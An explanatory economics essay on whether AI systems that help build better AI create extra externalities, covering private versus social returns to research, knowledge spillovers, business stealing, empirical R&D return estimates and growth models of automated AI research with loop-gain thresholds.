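# Do AI systems that improve AI create extra externalities?

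## What an externality from research is, and what could be extra about AI

An externality is a benefit or cost that one party creates for others without being paid or paying for it. Research is a standard example because a discovery usually helps people who never pay the discoverer. Economists have argued for decades that this tends to lead private companies to do too little research. AI companies now use their own AI systems to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods, so a better model helps to produce the next one. This feedback loop may make research more valuable to the company that pays for it. It is a separate question whether the loop also creates extra benefits or costs for everyone else.

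Suppose a lab (a company that develops advanced AI models) spends $100 million on computing time to look for a better training method, and finds one that halves the computation needed to train a model of a given capability. The lab uses the method to train its next model. Its researchers use that model to debug code and run experiments, and they reach their next improvement some months sooner. A year later, one of the lab's engineers moves to a rival company, which learns and adopts the method.

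In an invented example, the lab keeps the $90 million it saves on its own training runs and the $30 million it gains because its next improvement arrives early. It also makes $40 million in extra profit from customers who pay for the better model, although $25 million of that is profit the rival used to make. Other effects don't appear in the lab's accounts. Customers value the new model at $50 million more than they pay for it, the rival saves $60 million by using a method it did not fund, and nobody charges the lab for the $25 million in profit the rival loses.

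The private return is what the organisation paying for research or compute gains from one more unit of it. If the unit is this one project, the private return is $160 million. The social return is what everyone gains, including that organisation. Here it is $245 million, which is the $160 million plus the customers' $50 million and the rival's $60 million, minus the $25 million that was only transferred. The social return is therefore $85 million more than the private return, or about 1.53 times as large. The difference and the ratio can move in opposite directions, so it matters which one is meant.

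Companies decide how much to spend on research based on their private return. Without subsidies, a company keeps spending until the last dollar of research brings it back just one dollar. *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (2026) measures the social return against that benchmark. A lab that profits from its own feedback loop therefore already spends more because of it, and needs no subsidy to take the $30 million into account.

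### Ideas, chips and people

The competitor could use the training method without taking it away from the lab. Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), a founding paper of modern growth theory, calls a good rival if one person's use prevents another's, and non-rival if one person's use doesn't limit another's at all. A training method is non-rival in this sense, but chips are rival. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), for example, a lab divides its chips between serving customers, research on capability and research on safety, and chips put to one use are unavailable for the others.

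Excludability, a separate attribute, is the owner's ability to stop others from using a good. It depends on law and technology as well as on the good. A lab can keep a training method secret, at least for a while. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told prospective shareholders in November 2026 that its "compute multipliers" give it an advantage that competitors would find hard to replicate. A method with a fourfold multiplier needs 25 units of compute to train a model that would otherwise take 100. The programmer Simon Willison published extracts from the presentation and also quotes Anthropic's statement that its terms of service forbid using Claude to develop competing models (Willison 2026). When such exclusion fails, the result is a knowledge spillover, an externality in which one organisation's discoveries help others without full payment. The leakage share is the fraction of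 a company's research gain that rivals can use without paying.

Human skill is rival in Romer's scheme because it is tied to a person's body, so training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. A trained AI model is neither clearly rival nor clearly nonrival, because its skill can be copied at trivial cost but every copy needs chips to run on.

So a lab buys mostly rival inputs to make something non-rival. It hires researchers, and it buys or rents compute for three purposes. Training compute goes into the models that the lab releases. Experimental compute tests research ideas. Inference compute runs existing models, for customers or for the lab's own staff. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research group Epoch AI, report that labs also use compute before the final run for experiments at various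 scales, synthetic data and whole models that nobody releases. Popular accounts leave out most of this experimental work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference for customers. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026).

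The feedback loop depends on the inference that a lab buys for its own researchers. In an OpenAI chart that Willison reproduces, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. The share of labs' research budgets that goes to this inference is unknown. Cunningham and colleagues looked for data and found none.

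Researchers are scarce as well as rival, so when a lab hires a scientist away from another firm's research, society loses whatever that scientist would have found there. *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* values this loss at the social return of the displaced research, which can be well above the salary the lab pays.

### Four distortions

*Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 2000) combines in one growth model four reasons why companies may do more or less research than would be best for everyone.

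In Romer's account, every new design makes all later researchers more productive. Nobody can charge them for this benefit, so the price of the design leaves it out, and companies do too little research. Research can also make later discoveries harder. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, and Cunningham and colleagues allow for the possibility that raising it makes the next improvement harder to find. If so, a lab that takes the easy discoveries leaves harder ones to everyone else without compensating them.

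Customers keep part of an invention's value, because even a company with a monopoly usually cannot charge each buyer the most that buyer would pay. This too pushes research below the best level, and Romer thought it as important as the benefit to later researchers.

Duplicated effort pushes the other way, toward too much research. Two labs that keep their results secret may each pay for the same failed experiment. A lab that joins the search counts the full value of its findings when it sets its budget, even though others would have found some of them anyway. Most research compute goes into exploration, so the potential waste looks large, though nobody outside the labs knows how much of their exploration overlaps. Leaks weaken a lab's reason to explore, but they also reduce this waste by saving rivals from exploring the same ground again. A competitor who learns what works "could replicate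 the results for a fraction of the original cost", according to Epoch AI, as quoted by longform.social.

Business stealing, which Jones and Williams call creative destruction, also leads to too much research. It is the profit an innovator takes from rivals, like the $25 million in the example, which benefits the innovator but adds nothing for society. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares this profit with the value that customers keep when companies buy AI capability with compute. If similar companies take each other's investment plans as given, they invest more than a planner would exactly when the profit that extra capability takes from rivals exceeds the value it gives users that the company doesn't collect. The ratio of that profit to that value rises with profit margins and with rivals' share of the market. The planner counts only profits, users'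 gains and the cost of compute, so the condition leaves out knowledge that leaks to other labs.

Theory alone doesn't determine whether the four effects together lead to too much or too little research. In Jones and Williams's calibrated model, companies typically did too little, and the only exceptions involved duplication.

### Increasing returns without an externality

Discussions of AI progress often conflate increasing returns inside a firm, a "spillover" from one technology to another in a growth model, and an externality between parties. Of these, only an externality makes private and social returns differ.

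Romer uses a disk drive to illustrate increasing returns within a single firm. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering on the design of a 20-megabyte drive, and one factory with 100 workers makes 100,000 of them a year. A second factory and another 100 workers double the output, because the firm does not have to design the drive again. If the firm also doubled the engineering hours and so designed a 30-megabyte drive, it would double every input and triple the storage it produced. With *A* for ideas, *X* for the rival inputs and λ any number above one, *F*(*A*, λ*X*) = λ*F*(*A*, *X*), and therefore *F*(λ*A*, λ*X*) > λ*F*(*A*, *X*).

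Increasing returns rule out perfect competition, since a firm that sold at marginal cost and paid each input the value of its marginal product would lose money. In the goods-producing part of Romer's economy, market power solves this problem because the owner of a design charges more than marginal cost and so recovers what the design cost. In the research part, researchers build on each other's designs without paying, which is an externality. The same non-rival knowledge produces increasing returns in both parts.

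A lab's feedback loop can work the way the goods sector does. Anthropic told investors that its multipliers stack, each new one adding to those before it, and that Claude will in time discover them by itself. If the company is right and keeps the methods to itself, it owns these increasing returns. If the loop in the invented figures were worth $60 million to the lab instead of $30 million, the private return would rise to $190 million and the social return to $275 million. The difference would still be $85 million, so outsiders would gain nothing from the stronger loop, and the ratio would fall from 1.53 to about 1.45. For the ratio to rise, outsiders would have to gain more than 53 cents for each extra dollar that the lab keeps. Whether they do depends on what leaks and what customers get, and neither can be inferred from the strength of the loop.

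The word "spillover" does not always mean an externality. Cunningham and colleagues use "direct spillover" for the effect of the existing level of algorithmic efficiency on the rate of new improvements. Their model has a single stock of algorithms and no separate companies, so the term cannot refer to unpaid help from one company to another. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study a feedback loop across research sectors, as when better software speeds up chip design. A company that designs its own chips and trains its own models could capture that benefit itself, in which case it would not be an externality.

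The phrase "recursive self-improvement" does not identify an externality either. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, notes that some writers apply it whenever models help to produce better models, and others only to fully autonomous growth. Neither usage depends on who gets the gains.

Burtsev's (2026) model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* separates the gain that a lab's progress returns to the same lab from the gain that passes to another. Gains can pass between labs because they watch their competitors, exchange scientific information, reuse software, recruit from the same pool of people and sometimes have access to the same models. Such a transfer is an externality only to the extent that the recipient doesn't pay for it. For example, a lab that rents a rival's model at the market price has paid for at least part of the help.

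### Three possible answers

AI systems that improve AI may create no extra externality. Labs would keep or sell some of the gains, and the rest would spill over to others, as with any other discovery. Research would become more valuable and labs would do more of it, but the four distortions would stay in the same proportions as before.

Or the loop may enlarge the externalities that research already has. If a training method leaks to a rival, it improves the rival's next model, which then helps the rival's researchers, so the rival's own loop multiplies the effect of the leak. Burtsev shows how much this could matter. The loop gain is the percentage improvement that a one per cent improvement returns after one full turn of the loop. If it is above one, progress accelerates by itself. Suppose each of two labs has a loop gain of 0.7, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find, and each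 also picks up 0.4 of any improvement the other makes. Either lab's progress would fade on its own, but if both improve by one per cent, each gets back 0.7 per cent from its own work and 0.4 per cent from the other's. That is 1.1 per cent in total, so progress at both labs accelerates. These numbers are made up, and Burtsev offers scenarios rather than estimates for actual labs. Business stealing could grow in a similar way, because a lead is worth more if it helps a lab build the next one.

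The loop may also create externalities that ordinary research hardly has. Many familiar harms of AI would exist even if humans did all AI research unaided, including the data centres' use of electricity and water, lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks that *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists among the possible externalities. The loop could add speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect that faster change may make the transition harder for workers, happen too quickly for regulators and courts to keep up, open large gaps in power between companies or states, and leave less time to put safeguards in place. Gan describes one such effect, the "hazard externality", in which a catastrophe would destroy every lab's stake, but each lab counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds, which is a third if there are three equal labs. A lab that went equally fast by buying more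 chips would create the same externality, so the loop is responsible only for the speed it adds.

If the loop of AI improving AI does create extra externalities, they may support opposite policies. Discoveries that leak benefit outsiders, which is a reason to want more research than labs choose to do, while dangers that outsiders share are a reason to want less. A strong loop could increase both the benefits and the dangers.

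## How large the gap is for ordinary research

In studies of listed American companies, research returns roughly two to four times as much to society as to the company that pays for it. People did that research without much help from AI, so the studies provide a baseline, and an externality counts as extra only if AI research departs from it. The baseline is uncertain because the estimates have changed considerably between versions of the same study.

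### Spillovers and business stealing

Knowledge spillovers help other companies and business stealing hurts them, so a study that combines all the research in an industry can't distinguish the two effects. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated them by measuring how close firms are in technology and, independently, how close they are in products.

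This works because many pairs of firms are close in technology or product markets, but not both. In a draft of the study, Bloom and colleagues (2010) give the example of IBM, Apple, Motorola and Intel, which all worked on similar technology. Only IBM and Apple competed in personal computers, and only Intel and Motorola competed in semiconductors. A discovery at Intel could therefore help Apple without reducing Apple's sales, while Motorola might learn from the discovery but also lose customers to Intel.

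Bloom and colleagues use patents to measure how close two firms are in technology. If *S* lists the share of one firm's patents in each technology class, and *T* lists the same shares for the other, their closeness is *S*·*T* / (|*S*||*T*|). This is one if the shares are identical and zero if the firms have no class in common. Closeness in products uses the same formula with shares of sales in each industry. For each firm, they add up the research of all other firms, once weighted by closeness in technology and once by closeness in products. They then estimate how each total affects the firm's market value, productivity, patents and research spending.

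A promising new field could distort the results. Every firm in it might do more research and become more productive, which would look like firms learning from each other even if none had. Bloom and colleagues therefore also used changes in state and federal tax credits, which affect the cost of a firm's research for reasons unrelated to how promising its field is.

For 705 firms over about twenty years to 2001, the estimated social return to research was 55.0 per cent and the estimated private return was 20.7 per cent, a ratio of about 2.7. The paper's 2010 draft, covering the same period, gave estimates of 38 and 20 per cent, a ratio of 1.9.

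Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, extended the data to 2015 and to 1,985 firms. They found a social return of 57.7 per cent and a private return of 13.6 per cent, or about four to one. They calculated these returns from estimates of how research affects output. A firm's output rises by 0.015 per cent when its own stock of research grows by 1 per cent, and by 0.231 per cent when the research of firms close to it in technology grows by 1 per cent. Multiplying these elasticities by 2.345, the median firm's ratio of annual output to research stock, gives the extra output per year from one more dollar of research.

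Business stealing lowers a firm's market value by 0.086 per cent when its product rivals increase their research by 1 per cent. Lucking and colleagues assume that half of this fall reflects lost output and half lower prices. They also treat all firms as alike, so a firm's research takes as much from its rivals as theirs takes from it.

| Effect of one more dollar of research | Private return (percentage points) | Social return (percentage points) |
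| --- | --- | --- |
| The firm's own output | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Business taken from rivals | 10.1 | 0 |
| Output gained by firms close in technology | 0 | 54.2 |
| Total | 13.6 | 57.7 |

About three quarters of the private return is therefore business taken from rivals. That share depends on the assumption that half of the fall in market value reflects lost output. If all of the fall did, the private return would be 23.7 per cent and the ratio of social to private return would be 2.4. If none of it did, the private return would be 3.5 per cent and the ratio more than 16. The social return is the same in every case, so it is much more secure than the four-to-one ratio.

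This estimate also has weaknesses. When Lucking and colleagues use only the variation caused by tax credits, the effect of other firms' research on a firm's market value falls by two thirds, perhaps because good news about a whole field had inflated the original estimate. The effect on productivity, which is used to calculate the social return, becomes slightly larger. But they measure productivity from sales, which a firm can raise with technology it has licensed at full price, so some of the 54.2 points may not be an externality. On the other hand, sales don't capture much of the value that customers get without paying for it, and the sample leaves out unlisted companies.

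The gap between social and private returns seems to have been stable. Using national figures for output and research, Lucking and colleagues estimated that the social return was 64 per cent in 1985 and 61 per cent in 2015, while the private return rose from 15 to 18 per cent. (In an earlier version, *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen found that the ratio of social to private returns rose from three to four.) However, in the decade around the dot-com boom, spillovers to market value were 48 per cent larger than in the late 1980s. Little of this increase appeared in productivity, and Lucking and colleagues attribute it to investors' enthusiasm for companies that did a lot of research. Share prices in an AI boom could exaggerate spillovers in the same way.

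An average over industries also hides large differences. According to Bloom and colleagues, smaller firms generate lower social returns because they tend to work in technological niches where few others can use their discoveries. Business stealing was strongest in pharmaceuticals, where companies often develop close substitutes for each other's drugs. The leading AI labs work on similar methods and compete for the same customers, so spillovers and business stealing among them are probably both large. Estimating either from the labs alone would be hard, because the method needs firms that are close in technology but not in products, or the reverse.

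### How much research would be best

The best amount of research for a country depends on how quickly the return falls as research expands, so a social return four times the private return does not mean that the country should do four times as much. In *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, Jones and Williams (1998) calculated the best amount from economists' existing estimates.

Those estimates mostly came from regressions of an industry's productivity growth on its research spending as a share of sales. In the studies that Jones and Williams (1997) collect in a working-paper version, the return averages about 28 per cent when it includes only gains to the industry that does the research, and nearly 100 per cent when it also includes gains to industries that use the results. There was reason to distrust these numbers, because the regressions treat research as another kind of capital, like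 machinery, and do not explicitly account for duplicated effort or the effect of today's discoveries on later research.

Jones and Williams show that these omissions matter surprisingly little. They treat an idea as an asset that society buys, holds for a while and sells. While society holds it, the idea raises output and may make later research easier. But if later research becomes easier, ideas become cheaper to find, and the one that society holds loses value by the same amount. The benefit to later researchers and the loss in value cancel out. What remains is

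true social return = estimated return + (1 − λ) × growth rate of the economy,

where λ is the percentage increase in new ideas from 1 per cent more research effort. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is below one and the old estimates are slightly too low, by at most the economy's growth rate. They are never too high, provided that the economy is growing steadily and the regressions have left out nothing important.

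Society should expand research until its return falls to what other investments earn. Jones and Williams put that at 7 per cent, the stock market's average real return over a century. In their model, the return to research is inversely proportional to its share of output, so quadrupling that share would cut the estimated return from 28 per cent to 7. They conclude in the working paper that the best amount of research is at least four times the actual amount, but give a more cautious "at least two to four times" in the published abstract.

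This calculation estimates the shortfall from the return alone, so it doesn't show which distortion is responsible. It covers only applied research by companies, not basic science. It also assumes steady growth, which fits AI poorly because spending on research compute has grown far faster than the economy. A regression on data from such a surge could leave out most of the benefits if they arrive later, or overstate the lasting return if discoveries are temporarily easy.

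### Averages and the next dollar

Two other estimates suggest a much larger gap. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 2.2 per cent of the value of their innovations. In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020), Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers calculated that a dollar spent on innovation brings society about $13 on average.

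Nordhaus found that in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001, profits rose very little when productivity rose, which suggests that innovators kept only a small share of the value they created. He estimated that they at first captured about 7 per cent of the gain, and that this extra profit then shrank by about a fifth each year as others caught up. The main weakness is that he counted productivity growth in general as innovation. Some of it comes from publicly funded science or from workers getting better at their jobs, and there may be no innovator who could have charged for it.

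Business stealing also doesn't show up in profits across the whole economy, because one firm's gain cancels another's loss. Without the business taken from rivals, the private return that Lucking and colleagues report would be 3.5 points, or about 6 per cent of the social return of 57.7 points. That share is much closer to Nordhaus's figure than the 24 per cent implied by their headline numbers, although the two studies measure slightly different things. A company may keep very little of the new value it creates and still earn a good return by taking its competitors' customers.

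Jones and Summers estimated the return to research without regressions. If a country stopped all research for a year, it would save the cost once, but it would miss a year's growth and be poorer in every later year than it would otherwise have been. If *g* is the growth rate, *r* the rate at which people discount the future and *x* the share of output spent on research, the value lost is *g*/*r* and the cost saved is *x*. With growth of 1.8 per cent, a discount rate of 5 per cent and research at 2.7 per cent of output, the ratio of value lost to cost saved, *g*/(*rx*), is about 13. Because the calculation starts from the growth of the whole economy, it already nets out business stealing and duplication.

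It also assumes that all of the growth comes from research. Jones and Summers tried correcting for factors such as the years new ideas take to spread and the machinery needed to use them. They found it hard to get the average below $4, and including benefits to health or to other countries could raise it above $20.

The average return, however, can differ from the marginal return, which is the return on one more dollar. Suppose a country spends four dollars on research, and they bring back $24, $12, $6 and $2. The average return is $11, but the fourth dollar brought back only $2, and a fifth would probably bring back less. A country deciding whether to abolish research needs the average return, while a lab deciding whether to buy more compute, or a government deciding whether to subsidise it, needs the marginal return.

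Duplicated research can push the marginal return well below the average. If 1 per cent more research yields only half a per cent more ideas, the marginal return is half the average, so Jones and Summers's average return of $13 implies a marginal return of about $6.50. Society would still gain a lot from more research. But the ratio may be lower than a half in a field where spending has just multiplied, and the next data centre could bring a poor return even if past AI research had a huge average return.

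Nordhaus's 2.2 per cent is also an average, so the next research project isn't necessarily worth 45 times as much to society as to the company that pays for it.

### Fields that feed other fields

These estimates all concern the amount of research, but a country could also spend the right amount on the wrong fields. In *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, Liu and Ma (2024) studied how a country should divide a fixed number of researchers among fields when discoveries in one help the others. They traced these links through citations in more than 36 million patents from 1976 to 2020, which came from over 40 patent authorities and were sorted into 131 technology classes. For example, if a large share of the citations in medical patents goes to computing patents, they treat computing as an important source of ideas for medicine.

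In the model by Liu and Ma, the number of innovations in a field depends on how many researchers work there and on the existing knowledge in every field, weighted by these citation shares. A field is central if others draw on it heavily, especially if those others are themselves central. Consider an invented economy with two fields, chips and games. Chip patents make 90 per cent of their citations to chips and 10 per cent to games, while game patents make 60 per cent to chips and 40 per cent to games. The centrality scores that fit these shares are 6/7 for chips and 1/7 for games. (The score for chips is 0.9 × 6/7 + 0.6 × 1/7, which is again 6/7.)

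A planner who cared only about long-run growth would allocate researchers in proportion to these centrality scores, putting 86 per cent of them into chips. A planner who cared only about the present would follow consumers' spending, which might be 20 per cent on chips and 80 per cent on games. The best allocation is a weighted average of the two, and a more patient planner puts more weight on the centrality scores. Patience matters because a chip discovery helps games, the improved chips and games help the next round of research, and an impatient planner gives little weight to the later rounds.

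Fields linked by citations might advance together only because they benefit from the same luck. To check, Liu and Ma used changes in research taxes that affected some fields more than others. Innovation in a field rose after earlier innovation in the fields it cites, but not after innovation in the fields that cite it. If shared luck explained the link, innovation would have risen in both cases.

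Liu and Ma estimate that switching from its actual research allocation in 2010 to the best one would have benefited the United States as much as raising consumption by 8.04 per cent in every year from then on. Japan, which had the most efficient allocation, would still have gained 5.64 per cent. The American estimate has changed a lot between versions of the paper. Liu and Ma (2021) estimated that the United States would gain more than 19.6 per cent just from matching Japan's efficiency.

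Germany would have gained only 4.09 per cent, although its allocation was less efficient than Japan's, because it relies more on foreign knowledge. About 70 per cent of the citations in American patents go to other American patents, while in Germany, China and South Korea the domestic share is well below half. Suppose a country's game designers build mainly on foreign chip patents. More chip research at home then adds little to their work, and they get the foreign knowledge whether or not their own country funds any chip research. The best policy for that country acting alone is to put more researchers into what its consumers want now, but this ignores how its chip research would have helped foreigners. If every country reasoned this way, central fields could get too little research worldwide.

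### AI as a central field

Computing and semiconductors are among the most central classes in Liu and Ma's network, and AI research belongs to the first and depends on the second. That doesn't show that AI research gets too little money, because a central field can be overfunded if it gets more than its high score justifies. Liu and Ma find that central fields do tend to get more money than others, and the best allocation in their model strongly predicts the actual one, above all in the most innovative countries. They do find too little American research in the class that contains most semiconductor technology, but they find the same in waste management and alternative energy, which don't especially resemble AI.

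The data are also old for judging AI research. The welfare estimate starts from spending in 2010, before deep learning became commercially important, and none of its 131 classes is specific to AI. AI labs' spending has grown enormously since then, so a field that had too little research in 2010 may now have its best share, or well over it.

Even a perfectly up-to-date network would not show whether companies fail to capture the value of central research. A patent citation links an invention to an earlier one, but it doesn't show whether the later inventor paid to use the earlier work. The same company may even own both patents. If every other field needs a chip designer's products and the designer charges them all, its private return already includes much of the value that makes chip design central. Liu and Ma deliberately take no position on how companies behave. They compare the actual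 allocation with the best one, which measures misallocation but does not show that an externality caused it.

They also hold the total amount of research fixed, so more researchers for AI would mean fewer elsewhere, possibly in medicine, another of the most central fields. Their result therefore can't support the claim that AI needs more money on top of what other fields receive. It doesn't cover automated research either, which Davidson and colleagues model and in which AI could add to the supply of researchers instead of competing for it.

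Showing that AI is underfunded because of spillovers would require evidence that AI labs capture a smaller share of the value of an extra discovery than innovators in other fields do. Patents provide little evidence on this, because a training method that a lab keeps secret leaves no citations to trace. AI labs may capture more than the usual share because of secrecy, or less because engineers take what they know to new employers.

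## Growth models in which AI does AI research

Long before anyone applied growth models to AI, the models included a feedback loop in which researchers build on earlier discoveries. Adding a second loop, in which AI improves AI, gives an exact condition for when progress accelerates by itself. Based on the rough figures available in 2026, AI research had not yet met this condition, though more automation could change that.

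### Researchers and past ideas

Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed the model from which most of this work starts. If *A* is the stock of ideas and *L* is the number of researchers, a common way to write it is

new ideas per year = *L*^λ × *A*^φ.

As in the formula by Jones and Williams, λ is the percentage increase in new ideas from 1 per cent more research effort. The other exponent, φ, is the percentage increase in new ideas from a 1 per cent larger stock of existing ideas. φ is positive if past discoveries help researchers on balance, and negative if they mostly leave harder problems.

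With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate of ideas rises only if φ is above one. Suppose φ is 0.5, λ is one, and the stock of ideas has quadrupled. The same researchers make twice as many discoveries a year as before, but the stock grows at half its earlier rate. Keeping the growth rate steady would take twice as many researchers. In the long run, ideas grow at λ/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of the research workforce. If the workforce grows by 2 per cent a year in this example, ideas grow by 4 per cent.

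In Romer's model φ is exactly one, so a country with more researchers grows faster forever. Jones rejected this because it conflicts with the record of industrialised countries. In his revised model, long-run growth depends on population growth, since a country can't keep adding researchers unless its population grows. AI could remove that limit if it supplied research effort without population growth.

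### Machines that do research tasks

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) adds AI to this model. Cunningham and colleagues regard the paper as the foundation of the economics of recursive self-improvement. The paper divides research into tasks such as obtaining data, running experiments and solving equations. People do some of these tasks and machines do the rest, and automation means that machines take over more of them.

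Much depends on whether a surplus of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Aghion and colleagues mostly assume that it can't. If machines take over some tasks and automation stops there, the tasks left to people soon limit everything else. Research gets a lasting boost, but its long-run growth rate stays the same as long as φ is below one. The economist William Baumol had noticed a similar pattern across industries. As farming and manufacturing became more productive, services that improved slowly took up more of the economy, and growth came to depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

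Automation that never stops has a stronger effect. Suppose 100 researchers share 100 tasks, and machines take over half of the remaining tasks every decade. Each remaining task has two researchers after ten years and four after twenty, without any new hiring. This concentration of effort can replace population growth in the Jones model. The stock of ideas grows faster than it would without automation, but its growth rate levels off instead of rising forever.

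If machines do every research task, growth can keep accelerating. Discoveries then depend on the number of machines, which the economy can increase by investing its own output. Acceleration requires only that φ be above zero, whereas previously it had to be above one. Aghion and colleagues show that output would then become infinite in a finite time, which they call a singularity.

A simplified version, in which the stock of ideas stands in for the machines, shows how this could happen. Suppose ideas grow by 10 per cent a year at first, and each 1 per cent increase in the stock raises the growth rate by 0.5 per cent (not 0.5 percentage points). Growth reaches 20 per cent after ten years, 40 per cent after fifteen and 80 per cent after seventeen and a half, and it rises without limit as year twenty approaches. A real economy would run short of something essential before then, and the equation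 would no longer describe it.

Explosive growth doesn't even require full automation if tasks can replace each other more easily. Let *a* be the share of production tasks and *f* the share of research tasks that machines do. Let σ be the percentage increase in output from 1 per cent more ideas, before any new investment. The condition that Aghion and colleagues derive is then

[σ/(1 − *a*)] × [*f*/(1 − φ)] > 1.

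The left bracket is the percentage by which the stock of machines eventually grows when ideas increase by 1 per cent. The right bracket is the percentage by which ideas eventually grow when the stock of machines increases by 1 per cent. Their product is the loop gain, which measures the effect of going once around the loop. If machines do half the tasks in both production and research, and φ is also a half, the loop gain is 2σ.

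Aghion and colleagues have several doubts about these scenarios. Some essential task may resist automation. Even if none does, good ideas may be running out, which could make φ zero or negative. An AI that could absorb far more literature than a person might overcome the growing burden of learning a field, but it wouldn't change which ideas are left to find. Physical processes may also improve slowly however clever the researchers are. Computers became about 100 billion times faster after the Second World War, but thermodynamics limited how much power plants could improve, and economic growth did not accelerate.

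Incentives could also stop the explosion. Aghion and colleagues describe innovations that take two steps, one by machines and another by human researchers. If AI completes its step almost instantly, a newer innovation displaces each one before its human inventors can earn much from it. Their private return falls towards zero, and innovation slows or stops. Business stealing usually leads companies to do too much research, but here AI makes it so severe that they may do too little.

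### A loop through AI capability

Buying more machines can get more research out of AI, and so can better algorithms, which make each AI system more useful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add AI capability to the Jones model. Capability depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute, and it helps human researchers improve algorithmic efficiency further.

An increase in algorithmic efficiency now affects later research in two ways. It has the direct effect that Jones describes, φ, and it raises capability, which speeds up research. With researchers and compute held fixed, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

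φ + (effect of capability on discoveries × effect of efficiency on capability) > 1,

where each effect is an elasticity. For example, suppose that φ is 0.4, that 1 per cent more efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and that 1 per cent more capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.2 per cent. The total is 0.4 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8, so progress still slows unless someone adds researchers or compute. If capability became twice as useful for research, the total would be 1.2 and progress would accelerate.

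This gives AI a role without requiring it to replace all human researchers. Even full automation does not guarantee acceleration, because improvements might become so much harder to make each year that progress slows anyway.

To make the condition easier to measure, Cunningham and colleagues combine human labour, experimental compute and AI labour into one quantity, research effort. They subtract φ from both sides of the condition and divide by 1 − φ. The loop gain is then the product of three factors:

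return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency.

The return to research, λ/(1 − φ), is the long-run percentage increase in algorithmic efficiency from 1 per cent more research effort. It already allows for ideas becoming harder to find. The other two factors account for how better algorithms affect research effort in turn.

### The 15 per cent threshold

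When progress is steady, the return to research equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. They assume that research effort also triples, because staff numbers at leading labs have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. These figures imply a return of about one.

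Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one scale. Across models, doubling training compute is associated with a gain of about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. In their units, the response of capability to efficiency is 6.5, so one extra point takes roughly 15 per cent more efficiency (1/6.5).

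If the return to research is one, raising efficiency by 15 per cent takes 15 per cent more research effort. An extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15 per cent for the loop to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

No study has measured that response directly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent. The two models differ by 16 points. In early 2025 there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster, but Anthropic staff later reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points compounds at about 9 per cent per point, which implies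 a loop gain of about 0.6.

Cunningham and colleagues distrust the 9 per cent figure, partly because they think the staff very probably overestimated their own speed-up. The survey also covered only people's work, which is just part of research effort. In one estimate they cite, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has that weight, quadrupling it raises total research effort by only about 59 per cent, or 3 per cent per point.

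An average over 16 points may also hide a rising trend. Cunningham and colleagues think the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If so, the latest point could be worth well over 9 per cent even if the average is too high. The calculation also mixes models, because the staff's estimate came with Claude Mythos Preview and the 16-point difference comes from another model.

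The threshold is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate, covering every stage of training, that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. With a threefold annual increase in research effort, that figure would raise the return to research to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, so the 9 per cent would exceed it. But research effort may now be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort quadrupled each year while efficiency tripled, the threshold would rise to 19 per cent.

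Labs' budgets offer another way to estimate the missing factor. If a lab spends its money efficiently and a tenth of its research budget goes to running AI for research, then 1 per cent more AI labour raises total research effort by about a tenth of a per cent. Older estimates imply that gaining one index point has the same effect as running roughly 15 to 30 per cent more AI labour. A point would therefore raise total effort by 15 per cent only if running AI for research took at least half the research budget. Labs don't publish this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low. That supports their conclusion that the loop gain is below one, though it could quickly become outdated.

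### What a loop gain below one can do

A loop gain of 0.6 would still make research much more productive. Suppose a lab permanently increases its research effort by 1 per cent, and the return to research is one. The extra effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by 1 per cent directly. The improved AI then contributes more to research, which adds 0.6 per cent, and that gain leads to another 0.36 per cent, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 per cent. With a loop gain of 0.8, the total would be 5 per cent, so the benefit grows rapidly well before progress becomes self-sustaining.

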